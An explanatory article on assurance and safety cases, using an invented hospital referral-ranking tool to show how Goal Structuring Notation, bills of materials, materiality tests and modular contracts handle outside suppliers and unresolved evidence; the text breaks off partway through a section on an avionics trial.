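# How assurance cases handle external dependencies and unresolved evidence

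## What an assurance case is and how outside components enter it

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. The property may be security or availability, for example; when it is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, maintains a standard notation for drawing these arguments. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines every case in terms of "a defined application in a defined environment". A case for an insulin pump in routine use at home therefore provides little support for using the same pump in an ambulance.

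*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to industrial disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Rail, aviation, nuclear power, medicine and defence now use them, and developers of AI systems have begun to. A case is meant to help somebody make a decision, and SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) names several: whether to deploy a system, whether it needs changes, whether to collect more evidence, and when to retire it.

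Most organisations put systems into service that rely on bought components, licensed data or services run by other companies. An external dependency is anything outside the case author's control whose properties the argument relies on. Such dependencies are awkward because the author has to defend a conclusion that depends on facts somebody else controls.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

One common format divides an assurance case into claims, arguments and evidence. *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra) derives this format from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how people reason in law, science and ordinary conversation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives current definitions of the three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object.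 Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. For example, if the claim is that a device answers within two seconds and the evidence is a log of last month's response times, the argument has to explain why those times are a good guide to next month's.

Standards are more precise than everyday usage. The SCSC guidance reproduces an international definition under which a claim can include limits on how long and under what conditions it applies. Authors can easily forget the time limit, which matters a good deal when a supplier can change a component at any time. The current vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. The words "will be" leave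 room for cases written before all the evidence is in.

For Bishop and colleagues, "evidence" can be a fact, a sub-claim that a lower argument supports, or an assumption, which is a statement the argument uses without supporting it. An assumption can therefore occupy the same place in the structure as a test report.

### An invented example: the hospital referral tool

The hospital in this example, its tool and its suppliers are invented. The hospital receives referral letters from family doctors. Staff used to read them in order of arrival, so a letter describing a probable cancer could wait behind routine requests. The hospital has built a tool that reads each letter and sorts the queue by urgency but never rejects a referral. A clinician then works down the queue, reads every letter and can move any of them up or down.

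Three parts come from outside the hospital. A hosted language model, which another company runs on its own computers, reads each letter and returns an urgency score. A licensed dataset contains past referrals from other hospitals, each graded for urgency by specialists, and the hospital uses it to test how well the tool ranks referrals. An online drug-interaction lookup checks the medicines named in a letter for dangerous combinations, and the tool ranks letters with such combinations higher.

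The top claim is that the tool is acceptably safe for ordering the hospital's outpatient referrals, with a clinician reading every letter. Five sub-claims support it.

| Name | Sub-claim | Outside component it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | The tool places urgent referrals high enough for a clinician to reach them in time | Hosted model |
| Measurement | Accuracy on the test referrals is a fair guide to accuracy on the hospital's own | Licensed dataset |
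| Medicines | The tool moves up any referral whose medicines interact dangerously | Lookup service, and the hosted model, which picks the medicine names out of the letter |
| Outage | If the model or the lookup does not answer, the tool sends the letter to a clinician unranked | Neither service has to work, but the hospital must know how each one signals a failure |
| Review | Clinicians read every letter and correct wrong placements | None |

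The case depends most on the hosted model, since ranking and medicines both fail if it misreads letters. If the dataset's urgency grades are wrong, the tool may still rank well, but the hospital can no longer tell whether it does. Bishop and colleagues recommend keeping claims about a system separate from claims about the quality of the case, and Hawkins likewise separates the argument about risk from the arguments that give people confidence in it. The measurement claim belongs with the confidence arguments, but a reader could miss this if it is listed beside the ranking claim.

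The suppliers cannot establish that their components are safe for the hospital to use because, as Bishop and colleagues point out, a component's safety depends on where it operates. A supplier can justify the claim that its component "does what it says on the tin", meaning that it matches its published specification, responds in time and fails in known ways. Whoever builds the component into a system must still show that it suits the application and does not interfere with other parts. For instance, the operator of the lookup service could show that its answers agree with a published list of interactions, but the hospital would have to show that the service recognises the abbreviations local doctors write in their letters.

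Lee and colleagues observe that third parties maintain many of the models in AI applications and may update them outside the system owner's control. Traditional certification assumes that the tested configuration does not change, but the hospital's language model could change the day after the hospital tests it.

### Drawing the argument

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, gives each kind of statement its own shape.

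| Element | Shape | What it holds | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim | "The tool places urgent referrals high enough for a clinician to reach them in time" |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the lower goals support the upper one | "Argument over each way an urgent referral could wait too long" |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | "Ranking accuracy report" |
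| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | Information that fixes the meaning or scope of a claim | The hospital's definition of "urgent" |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement the author leaves unsupported | "The model supplier announces every change of version" |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The reason for a claim or strategy | "The hospital's safety committee approved this list of delays" |

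Solid-headed arrows run from a goal down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows attach context, assumptions and justifications. An author who draws solid-headed arrows from one goal to two lower ones asserts that the truth of the lower two is enough to establish the upper one. An author who draws one from a goal to a circle asserts that the evidence is sufficient. Loops are not allowed, so a claim cannot help support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy marks an argument the author has not developed, and other symbols link arguments that different people have written separately.

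Assumptions deserve the closest reading where outside components are concerned. SCSC defines a GSN assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", meaning that the author asserts it without offering an argument for it. An assumption attached to a goal applies to the entire argument beneath that goal, and the standard does not require authors to repeat it lower down. A justification, by contrast, applies only to the element it is attached to.

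If the hospital attaches the assumption "The model supplier announces every change of version" to the top claim, every branch inherits it. A pharmacist who reviews only the medicines branch will see no oval there, though that branch depends on the supplier's announcements as much as the ranking branch does. If the author attaches the oval only to the ranking goal, the medicines claim lacks an assumption it needs, because the same model picks out the medicine names.

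Context has the same scope, and authors sometimes misuse it. SCSC gives the example of a statement, placed in a context symbol, that a system has no common-mode failures (single faults that disable several parts at once). SCSC would make that statement an assumption. The hospital could make the same mistake. "Hosted model, version 4" is legitimate context because it identifies the thing under discussion, but "The hosted model reads letters equally well whoever wrote them" is a substantial statement about performance. In a context symbol it would look like a definition, so a reviewer might not think to ask for evidence.

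### Evidence held elsewhere and evidence not yet produced

When an author reaches the bottom of a branch and has no evidence to cite, it is worth finding out why. Someone else may have the evidence. The model's supplier, for example, may have tested it on medical letters and filed a report that the hospital has never seen. Or the evidence may not exist because nobody has done the work. The hospital has not yet run its tool through a winter, when respiratory referrals crowd the queue, so it cannot obtain those results by negotiation.

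These gaps need different remedies. The hospital needs access to the supplier's report, perhaps through a contract or through an independent examiner who may read it when the hospital may not. For the winter trial, it needs time, money and a willingness to accept a bad result. The supplier already knows the report's result and may have commercial reasons to keep it quiet, whereas nobody knows how the trial will come out.

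An author often cannot tell which of these gaps they face. The hospital wants to know how often the specialists who graded the dataset agreed with one another. It may assume that the licensor measured this and spend months negotiating for a document that the licensor never wrote. It therefore makes sense to ask a supplier first whether the document exists. One gap can also turn into the other. SCSC lists evidence about a different version of the system as a common reason why evidence falls short. After an update to the hosted model, the supplier's old report still exists, but evidence about the version now in service may not.

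At the time of a decision, either gap leaves an open item, a term that covers missing evidence, unanswered objections and unconfirmed assumptions. SCSC's guidance accepts that a developing case will contain "aspirational claims", which no evidence yet supports, and warns against letting them become self-fulfilling. The guidance describes an argument in this state as valid but unsupported, so that the case is not yet sound. In logic, an argument is valid if its premises could not all be true and its conclusion false, and sound if the premises are also true. (Most assurance arguments are looser than this, and true premises make their conclusions probable and no more.)

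Soundness depends on whether the premises are true, regardless of who can show it, so "not yet sound" may be the wrong verdict when evidence is held elsewhere. If the supplier's unseen report is favourable and correct, the hospital's argument may already be sound, but the hospital still has no good reason to believe so. It lacks justified confidence, which is the core of assurance in the international vocabulary standard.

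### What a finished diagram can hide

Both gaps are easy to miss in a GSN diagram. A circle makes no claim, and contains only a noun phrase that refers to a document. The words "Supplier's evaluation on medical letters" look the same whether the hospital has studied the report, requested it and been refused, or merely assumed that it exists. Similarly, authors can write "Winter trial results" in a circle before or after the trial. The hollow diamond doesn't help because authors can put it only on goals and strategies. GSN also has a placeholder mark that can go on any symbol, but it belongs to the notation for reusable templates, and authors are supposed to fill in or remove such marks before they deliver the argument.

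Structural checks will not reliably catch the problem either. The review process in the SCSC standard includes a search for structural errors, such as circular reasoning and claims with nothing beneath them, and software can do some of this. But an evidence circle with a plausible title passes these checks even if the report it cites is absent. The absence would be exposed only later, when a reviewer confirms that each cited item exists and supports the claim above it. Complying with a standard offers no more protection. An earlier edition of the international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, required a case to have a top claim, argumentation, evidence and explicit assumptions, but set no requirements for their quality.

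SCSC acknowledges that GSN only documents an argument that somebody asserts and does not establish that the argument is true. Hawkins likewise treats the top claim of an insulin pump case, that the pump is adequately safe, as something to be assessed. Not all safety cases have been written this way. A Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, and Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that its safety case was "riddled with errors", missed the key dangers and amounted to a paperwork exercise. He concluded that proper care over the case would have saved the aircraft. Hawkins links such failures to confirmation bias, the habit of collecting support for a conclusion already reached. Outside components make this habit worse, because an author under pressure to finish can list a supplier's document as if it were in the file.

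When the evidence for a claim cannot be found, SCSC advises reworking the argument by stating what the available evidence does support, narrowing the claim to fit, and then revisiting every higher claim that relied on it. If the hospital has only test results on other hospitals' referrals, its ranking claim should be about those referrals until it has results of its own.

Authors can also record defeaters, which are doubts about or objections to a claim, a reasoning step or a piece of evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes an active search for defeaters part of building a case. A residual doubt is one that the author has examined and not removed, but has explicitly accepted as too small to change the decision. The categories of residual doubt in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) include doubts about factors beyond the developer's control, which would cover worries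 about a supplier's next update.

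## Finding the dependencies that matter and sorting them by kind

An author must notice that the argument relies on a supplier before recording a doubt about that supplier's next update. The hospital noticed three outside components because it chose them and signed contracts for them. Other dependencies come without a contract, such as the software inside a bought product, the company that runs a supplier's computers, and the people who labelled the test data. To find these, the author lists the components, traces each claim to whatever supports it, and asks whether the claim would still hold if each outside item failed, changed or disappeared.

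### Starting from a bill of materials

Engineers usually begin with a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components of a piece of software and the components inside those. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* describes it as a "nested inventory". The current baseline for its contents is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its foreign partners published in July 2026 to replace a 2021 list.

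AI systems need extra entries. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for them, in seven clusters. One cluster describes the bill itself, and the others cover the system as a whole, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. Several entries are useful to the author of an assurance case:

- The data-flow entry can include the interfaces of external services, so the hospital's drug-interaction lookup belongs in the bill even though the hospital installs nothing from its operator.
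- The model description includes lineage, meaning the earlier models from which a producer built this one. Lineage can reveal that two competing products have a common ancestor.
- If a producer gives no version number, whoever writes the bill should mark the version as unknown, which leaves the gap in plain sight.

In practice, AI bills of materials are often incomplete. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an open-source generator on 97,940 models from Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models. The generator scores each bill out of 100 for completed fields. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.70. Every bill had all the required fields, but these hold items such as the bill's own serial number and format version. The part that covers limitations, evaluation and training data was on average 19.51%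 complete. Only 38,542 bills named a dataset, and 211 had a model description that wasn't a placeholder.

The score counts completed fields without checking whether their contents are true, so even these figures may overstate how much accurate information the bills contain. The study covers public models, and the supplier of a hosted model could disclose more or less. An author should ask the supplier about a blank field rather than assume that the model has no training data or no known limitations.

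Even a complete bill of materials would omit some of the hospital's dependencies. The G7 group defines the bill as an inventory of the components used in building a system, so it would exclude the licensed dataset, which the hospital uses only to test the tool. It would also exclude the model supplier's promise to announce new versions, which isn't a component. The hospital can find such dependencies only by starting from its claims.

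### Following each claim down to its supports

The author takes one sub-claim at a time, asks what makes it believable, and asks the same of each answer. They follow each branch until they reach something they control or something external.

For the hospital's medicines claim to be true, the hosted model has to find every medicine named in the letter, the lookup has to recognise each name and hold correct interaction data, and the tool's ranking rule has to move the letter up the ranking. The hospital wrote the ranking rule but controls nothing else on this branch.

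The author then has to check the evidence for dependencies in the same way. Suppose the hospital tested the name-finding step on 400 letters and, because the pharmacists were too busy, had a second language model mark the answers. The medicines claim now depends on a model that is not part of the tool and would probably not appear in an inventory of its components. If the marking model overlooks the same misspelt drug names as the hosted model, the test will overstate how well the step works. Using a marking model from another company does not rule this out, because models from different companies can make correlated errors.

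Test data can have a similar problem. The licensed dataset comes with urgency grades from specialists, but the specialists may only have corrected grades that a language model drafted for the licensor. If that model is related to the hospital's hosted model, the accuracy figure would partly measure agreement between the two models. The hospital would have to ask the licensor how the specialists produced the grades.

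Bought tools deserve the same attention. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes several properties that people easily confuse. A tool with a fixed version and fixed settings gives repeatable results, but they may be wrong every time. Validation evidence, such as comparisons with known answers, supports the claim that the tool computes what it should. Formal qualification is a recorded approval under a standard, and a tool has it only if somebody has carried out the qualification process. None of these properties establishes that the calculation suits the question. For example, a well-validated statistics package will correctly compute the average accuracy of the hospital's tool, but the ranking claim is about the few urgent letters that the tool ranks too low.

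Some dependencies are side-claims, which are conditions that must hold for a reasoning step between claims to be sound, such as independence or completeness. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, keep side-claims apart from ordinary supporting claims because they are "often the main source of residual doubt". In its measurement argument, the hospital infers accuracy on its own referral letters from accuracy on other hospitals' letters, which is sound only if the two sets are alike. Whether they are alike depends on how family doctors write, which the hospital does not control and cannot buy from a supplier.

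### The materiality test

A material dependency is one whose failure, change or absence would leave a claim unsupported, though the claim may still be true. For example, after an update to the hosted model, the tool may rank letters as well as before, but the claim that it does is unsupported until someone tests the tool with the updated model.

Failure, change and absence need separate questions because the answers often differ.

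| Outside item | If it failed | If it changed | If it vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | It misreads letters, and the ranking and medicines claims lose their support | Both claims lose their support until the hospital tests the new version | Letters go to clinicians unranked, as the outage claim provides |
| Licensed dataset | Wrong grades leave the measurement claim unsupported | Nothing happens while the hospital keeps its own copy | Old results remain, but the hospital cannot use the dataset to test the next model version |
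| Drug-interaction lookup | It misses dangerous pairs, and the medicines claim loses its support | New severity labels could break the ranking rule | Letters go to clinicians unranked, provided the tool recognises the error signal |
| Icon library for the clinicians' screen | An icon looks wrong | An icon looks different | Buttons show words instead |

The icon library is an outside component and belongs in the bill of materials, but no claim rests on it. The lookup causes more trouble when it returns a wrong result than when it returns none, because the tool has a fallback only for the second case. That fallback is worth documenting. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, recommends specifying how each unavailable or untrusted dependency affects the system's permitted actions, timing and fallback. Doing so would help here, since an outage of ten minutes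 and one of ten days both count as "vanished". Ten days of unranked letters would bring back the delays that led the hospital to build the tool.

The author should ask these questions of each claim separately. If the hospital asked them only of the top claim, somebody could argue that nothing is material because a clinician eventually reads every letter. That satisfies the review claim, but the ranking claim is about reaching urgent letters in time, and it fails if a clinician finds a probable cancer at the bottom of the pile three weeks later.

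Removing one item at a time can also mislead. The hospital might add a second hosted model, from another company, to re-read every letter that the first ranks low. If either model failed, the other would still catch many urgent letters, so an author who removes them in turn may conclude that neither is material. But if both companies rent computers from the same cloud provider, or built their products on the same base model, a single fault could disable both. The author should therefore repeat the test for each supplier, and for each supplier's suppliers where the bill of materials lists them, by simultaneously removing everything that company provides.

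Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of how much sharing can matter. Testing gives an assessor 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods miss faults independently, combining them raises confidence to 99.5%. But if static analysis rules out only what testing has already ruled out, confidence stays at 95%. The survey of AI in robots lists software, communication, calibration and power as things that redundant parts may share. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites older research on multi-legged arguments, in which separate lines of support lead to one claim. That research explains why diverse evidence need not be independent.

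### A requirement that practitioners added

Little of the literature on auditing AI directly addresses how to find the dependencies that matter. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) set out to list what any audit of robustness should cover. A system is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or conditions change. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate every requirement. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.20% expressed agreement or strong agreement.

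The practitioners also wrote 586 substantive comments. Most of the proposed additions refined requirements already on the list. Only two comments, both about outside components, led Owotogbe and colleagues to add a new requirement, the 44th, called "External Component and Supply Chain Assurance". One respondent raised supply-chain risks and the auditor's limited access to other companies' products. The other asked for guidance on auditing foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) and third-party interfaces.

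Its wording covers "models, data, software, services, or infrastructure supplied by another organisation" on which the audited system depends. The audit should identify the external dependencies that can affect the robustness claim and assess how their failure or change could alter the system's behaviour. It should also state how "any inability to examine them limits the conclusion that can be drawn". Bills of materials are an optional aid.

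This is close to the materiality test, and it usefully adds a duty to disclose what the auditor could not examine. But an auditor who follows the wording and looks only for changes in the tool's behaviour would miss the hospital's licensed dataset. The dataset cannot alter that behaviour because the tool never uses it, but wrong grades would still undermine the measurement claim.

The evidence for the requirement is also weaker than the headline figures suggest. Respondents did not rate it because it came from their comments, and Owotogbe and colleagues call for further evaluation of its practical value. The 81.20% applies only to the other 43 requirements and measures whether respondents thought them relevant. Nobody has tried the set in a real audit. The respondents were fairly new to the work: 40% had less than a year of experience assessing or auditing robustness, 41% had one to three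 years, and more than half were aged 18 to 24. Still, the requirement has some support beyond the two comments it came from. Two other respondents raised related concerns, and earlier studies had found that third-party components can introduce failures into the systems around them.

### Sorting by role in the argument

Once the author has listed the material dependencies, sorting them by their role in the argument helps the author decide how to handle each one, because that role determines what the author must give the reader. Bloomfield and Rushby allow four kinds of item at the bottom of a completed argument.

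An external subcase is somebody else's argument with its own top claim. The author can copy all of it into the main case, or assess it separately and carry over only the confidence its top claim deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby compare the first option to a macro in programming and the second to a subroutine. Both options require somebody to read the supplier's argument.

An assumption has no support in the case, so an assessor or a subject expert has to estimate how likely it is to be true. If the estimate draws on records or analysis, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the case's author should perhaps expand the assumption into its own argument. In Ruiz López's *A Harmonized Compositional Assurance Approach for Safety-Critical Systems*, one team's assumption can be a claim that another team supports elsewhere, so the term does not always mean that support is missing. The agreement between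 the teams records how an assumption's failure would affect the component's guarantees.

To use evidence, the author first states what somebody measured, then argues for what the measurement means in this case. For example, the measured claim might be that a supplier's model matched doctors' urgency ratings on 91% of its test letters. The useful claim is that the model will rank this hospital's letters well, and the supplier's report can be accurate about the measurement without supporting that claim.

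Residual doubts are the remaining kind, and Bloomfield and Rushby grade them by the risk they carry:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Significant | Too large to accept, so the author must remove or reduce it |
| Minor | Acceptable alone, but many together might not be |
| Manageable | A group of minor doubts whose number and combined severity stay below the limit |
| Negligible | Trivial even when it occurs many times |

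The "minor" grade suits brief outages of an outside service. The hospital can occasionally tolerate two hours of unranked letters, but someone must count the outages.

All four roles belong to a finished argument. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the author to resolve unanswered defeaters and branches marked as unfinished before anyone assigns probabilities. If the author cannot decide which role an item plays, the item may just be unfinished work.

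### Sorting by kind of support

Items of evidence can deserve different treatment because only some can be closed for good. Tan's framework deals with AI in engineering work, where each task has conditions that somebody must satisfy before anyone relies on the result. Tan labels the support for each condition as a mathematical proof, data with statistical uncertainty, a recorded decision by a person or body with the authority to make it, or an engineering assumption backed by review, testing or experience. In Tan's terms, only proof "discharges" a condition, while the other kinds leave it "satisfied with stated evidence".

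Tan's scheme transfers well to classifying suppliers, although Tan did not design it for that purpose. For example, it helps distinguish a contract from a measurement. Tan treats a fixed version of an AI model as a condition that rests on organisational authority. If the hospital's supplier promises in writing to keep version 4 unchanged, the hospital knows whom to hold to that commitment, but the promise does not show that version 4 is unchanged.

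Data has a price, and it climbs steeply with the strength of the claim. Suppose that the hospital wants 95% confidence that the lookup misses no more than one dangerous drug pair in a hundred. By the formula that Tan gives, the hospital needs 299 independent test pairs without a single miss, and for one in a thousand it needs 2,995. The general formula is

$$k \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha}$$

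where k is the number of successful trials, α is the highest acceptable error rate and δ is the accepted chance of being misled, here 5%. The formula itself has a proof. Whether the test pairs resemble the prescriptions in the hospital's letters is another matter, and the hospital would need data or judgement to settle it. If it took all its pairs from a textbook, 299 successes would be a result about the textbook.

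The survey of AI in robots divides evidence differently, into formal, statistical, empirical and operational, and gives a limit for each. The limit on operational evidence matters when dealing with suppliers. A vendor may truthfully report that no customer has recorded any harm, but according to the survey, such a record may reflect limited use, cautious use or luck.

### Sorting by access and control

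The evidence an author can gather about a dependency depends on how much of it they can see, and their options if that evidence is bad depend on how much of it they can change. Authors often have one ability without the other. The hospital has the whole licensed dataset and can freeze its copy, but it cannot see how the specialists reached their grades. It can send the hosted model as many letters as it likes and record the scores, but it cannot look inside the model or stop the supplier from replacing it.

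Owotogbe and colleagues describe three levels of access for auditors:

| Level | What the auditor can examine |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's answers to the auditor's queries |
| White-box | The model's internal numbers and computations as well |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, data and the developer's own evaluation results |

Outside-the-box access would probably be more useful to the hospital than white-box access, because its staff could read a test report on medical letters but could do little with a language model's internal numbers.

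It also matters who controls the test. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026), on evidence that passes between organisations, warns against letting a producer define both the claim and the acceptance test. A model supplier that promises "clinical-grade triage" and also writes the test for it leaves its customers nothing to verify. The hospital can avoid this by setting its own pass mark for a test on its own letters before it asks the supplier for results, and it doesn't need to see inside the model to do so.

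### Sorting by speed of change

How fast a dependency can change limits how long evidence about it stays useful. The hospital's copy of the dataset does not change. The hosted model changes when the supplier releases a new version, perhaps every few months, and the lookup operator adds new interactions every night. The mix of letters changes with the seasons and whenever a new clinic opens, without anyone deciding to change it.

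It helps to compare how often a dependency changes with how long the author needs to retest it. If the hospital takes three weeks to repeat its ranking tests, it can keep up with a model that changes twice a year, but not with the lookup, whose data will have changed about twenty times before the results are in. For the lookup it needs a quicker check, such as a script that sends fifty known drug pairs every morning and raises an alarm if an answer differs.

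Fast-changing items also need dates. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* calls for records that let a customer determine whether evidence was valid for the event under review, since its status can differ by the time someone inspects it. For example, if a patient is harmed in March and the hospital finds a certificate in force in June, the certificate helps only if it also covered March.

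### The hospital's dependencies, sorted

The hospital can now list each material dependency on a separate line. In this example, the operator of the lookup has offered its own argument that the lookup's answers match a published list of interactions.

| What the case relies on | Role | Kind of support | Access and control | Speed of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hosted model ranks letters accurately | Evidence, from the hospital's own tests | Data | Can query it, but cannot inspect it or keep a version | With each release |
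| The model supplier announces every new version | Assumption | Organisational authority, through a contract clause | Can read the clause, but cannot watch the releases | When the contract comes up for renewal |
| The lookup's answers match a published list | External subcase, from the operator | Data that the operator gathered | Can query it and read a summary of the operator's tests | Every night |
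| The urgency grades in the dataset are right | Assumption | None yet | Holds the file, but not the grading records | Never, in the hospital's copy |
| The dataset's letters resemble the hospital's own | Evidence, from a comparison by two consultants | Engineering judgement | Can read both sets, but cannot control how doctors write | Slowly, and with the seasons |
| The model and the lookup rarely fail together | Residual doubt, graded minor | Data, from a year of outage records | Can read the provider's status page, but has no control | Within minutes |

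No line is supported by proof, so in Tan's terms the hospital has discharged nothing about its suppliers, and every line could reopen. That is probably normal for a case built on commercial services, and it would be odd to fault the hospital for it, but a reader who sees the word "verified" should know that the lines could reopen.

The lines need different kinds of work. The hospital has good evidence about the model today, but the next release could make that evidence obsolete, so the contract clause on the line below matters more than its wording suggests. If the supplier forgets to announce a release, the hospital will keep citing tests of a model it no longer uses. The operator's argument about the lookup needs careful reading, because it leaves local abbreviations for the hospital to handle. The outage line needs someone to count the outages and a threshold at which the doubt is no longer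 minor.

### When everything is material

Labeling every outside component material can lead a safety committee to overlook a serious gap. A cautious author may do it anyway, since nobody gets blamed for excess care. Suppose the hospital's bill of materials has 140 entries and the author marks them all. The safety committee then sees the hosted model on the same list as the icon library, and 140 suppliers receive a questionnaire. Most of the replies will be late or empty. The committee can then delay the tool over missing paperwork for icons, or get used to approving lists full of gaps. Getting used to gaps is more dangerous, because one of them may belong to the model.

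One practitioner in the study by Owotogbe and colleagues warned against "over-burdening low risk systems", and another proposed requirements tiered by risk. Naming the claim that each dependency affects helps avoid that burden. An author can write that a dependency is "material to the medicines claim, because a missed interaction would leave the letter low in the queue", but cannot give a similar reason for including the icon library.

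Material items also differ in urgency. Ruiz López describes how Airbus classified its suppliers by severity (how much their engineering work could affect the aircraft) and by confidence in their ability to deliver what they had contracted to. The hospital could use both scales. It would then spend its first month on the hosted model, where the stakes are high and the supplier has said little, and turn later to the lookup operator, which has opened its argument to inspection.

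### When an assumption stands in for a test

An author can make the opposite mistake by calling something an assumption when nobody has tried to check it. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the argument that some software is correct depends on the software having passed its tests, on the specification being right, and on the test oracle, which decides whether each test result is right. In their first version, the oracle's correctness is only an assumption, with 92% confidence. That is the lowest figure in the argument, and it reduces confidence in the whole argument to 96%.

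They then replace the assumption with an argument, in which reviewers examine the oracle and somebody checks that the specification is clear enough to test against. Confidence in the oracle rises to 98%, and so does confidence in the conclusion. A more detailed model of the same example shows a larger effect. Faulty software has a 33.07% chance of passing its tests when the oracle is unexamined, and a 13.33% chance when the testers first insist on a specification they are confident they can test against. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they invented the input probabilities, so the figures don't describe a real system. They do show why a weak oracle is worse than an ordinary gap in the evidence, since every test result depends on the oracle.

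The hospital's urgency grades are a test oracle. When the hospital reports that the tool ranked a letter correctly, it means that the tool agreed with a grade the hospital bought and never checked. The table lists those grades as an assumption with no support, but the hospital could test them. It has the whole file, the file does not change, and it employs specialists who grade referrals. It could give three of them 200 letters from the dataset with the grades hidden and count how often they disagree with the originals, which would take perhaps a week of the specialists' time. Before accepting any assumption about an outside component, an author should ask whether they already have the access needed to test it.

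## Writing a dependency into the argument

The hospital's list of dependencies is a separate document, so a reviewer who opens only the GSN diagram cannot see which claims rest on another company's work. GSN has symbols for showing this, which let an author split an argument into modules and link a claim in one module to a claim in another. A module can hold a subcase, so the hospital and its model supplier could each write their own subcase.

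Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, designed the first of these symbols for aircraft whose functions share a set of computers. Engineers can replace those functions or move them between computers, and a safety case for one fixed arrangement would need rewriting each time. Justifying every possible arrangement in advance would cost too much. Kelly instead divided the safety case to match the parts of the system, so that a change to one part could leave the arguments about the others intact.

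Each module has an interface that lists the claims its author has made public, the claims that still need support from elsewhere, and the context and assumptions that apply to each. SCSC allows authors to share the interface and keep the rest of the argument private, for instance to protect trade secrets. The hospital's model supplier could do this, but it would still have to disclose the limits of its claims. Kelly wanted the interface to include all of a module's context, however deep in the argument it sits, and cited the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of the harm undeclared assumptions can cause when engineers reuse a component.

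### Choosing a symbol

An author has five ways to show that a claim lacks support in its own module. One uses a safety case contract, which records how a claim in one subcase supports a claim in another, and under what shared context and assumptions. This contract is part of the argument and has no legal force, so the hospital would need one even if its purchase agreement with the supplier were perfect.

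| Symbol | Meaning | When to choose it | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away goal | Repeats, word for word, a claim from a named module | Someone has already made exactly the right claim, and the author expects to keep relying on that source | "The lookup's answers match the published list", from the operator's case |
| Module reference | Rests a claim on the entire argument in a named module | The claim needs everything in that module | A claim about network security that rests on the whole of the IT department's security case |
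| Contract reference | Points to a contract module, which explains how claims elsewhere support this one | The two claims differ in wording or context, or the source may change | "The hosted model scores at least 95% of urgent letters as urgent" |
| "To be supported by contract" mark | Another module should provide the support, under a contract the author has not named | The author knows that the support must come from outside, but has not settled how | "The specialists who graded the dataset agreed with one another" |
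| Undeveloped mark (hollow diamond) | Nobody has developed this line of argument | The remaining work belongs in this module | "The tool ranks letters as well in winter as in summer" |

An away goal is the simplest link. According to SCSC, an author who draws one asserts both that the cited claim supports the goal above it and that the claim's context is consistent with the context and assumptions that apply to that goal. The diagram has no separate symbol for the second assertion, so an author can make it without checking it.

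Suppose the lookup operator's claim covers drug names as they appear in a national register, while the hospital's medicines claim covers names as family doctors write them, including abbreviations. If the hospital draws an away goal directly beneath the medicines claim, it falsely asserts that these contexts are consistent. It could instead draw the away goal beneath a narrower claim about registered names and argue separately that the tool converts abbreviations correctly. That second argument has to stay outside the away goal because an author normally cannot add support beneath an away goal; its support belongs in the module where the claim was first made.

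Authors can also attach an away goal to a reasoning step as background. In Kelly's example, the author argues that a system is safe by going through its functions one at a time, which works only if the functions are independent. The author attaches the away goal "All functions are independent" to that step, and another module contains the argument for it. This works well for a side-claim that needs more than a sentence of defence.

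The last two symbols in the table correspond roughly to evidence held elsewhere and work not yet done. The match is not exact because the contract mark shows only where the author intends to get support. It would look the same even if the dataset's licensor had never measured how often its specialists agreed. SCSC also lets authors keep the mark after they have found the support, as long as a higher-level diagram of the modules shows the contract. A reviewer therefore needs to check that diagram before concluding that the item is open.

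### The avionics trial

The contract symbols came from an attempt to use Kelly's original method on an aircraft system. In 2006, the Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium that included BAE Systems and General Dynamics UK, began building a modular safety argument with funding from the UK Ministry of Defence. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, describes what went wrong and what the group changed.

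The main example has several applications running on one computer that must not communicate except through approved channels. The applications module contains the goal "Architecture prevents undesired communications between applications". Its author does not need to know how the computer's architecture achieves this, only that the architecture module will contain the argument that it does.

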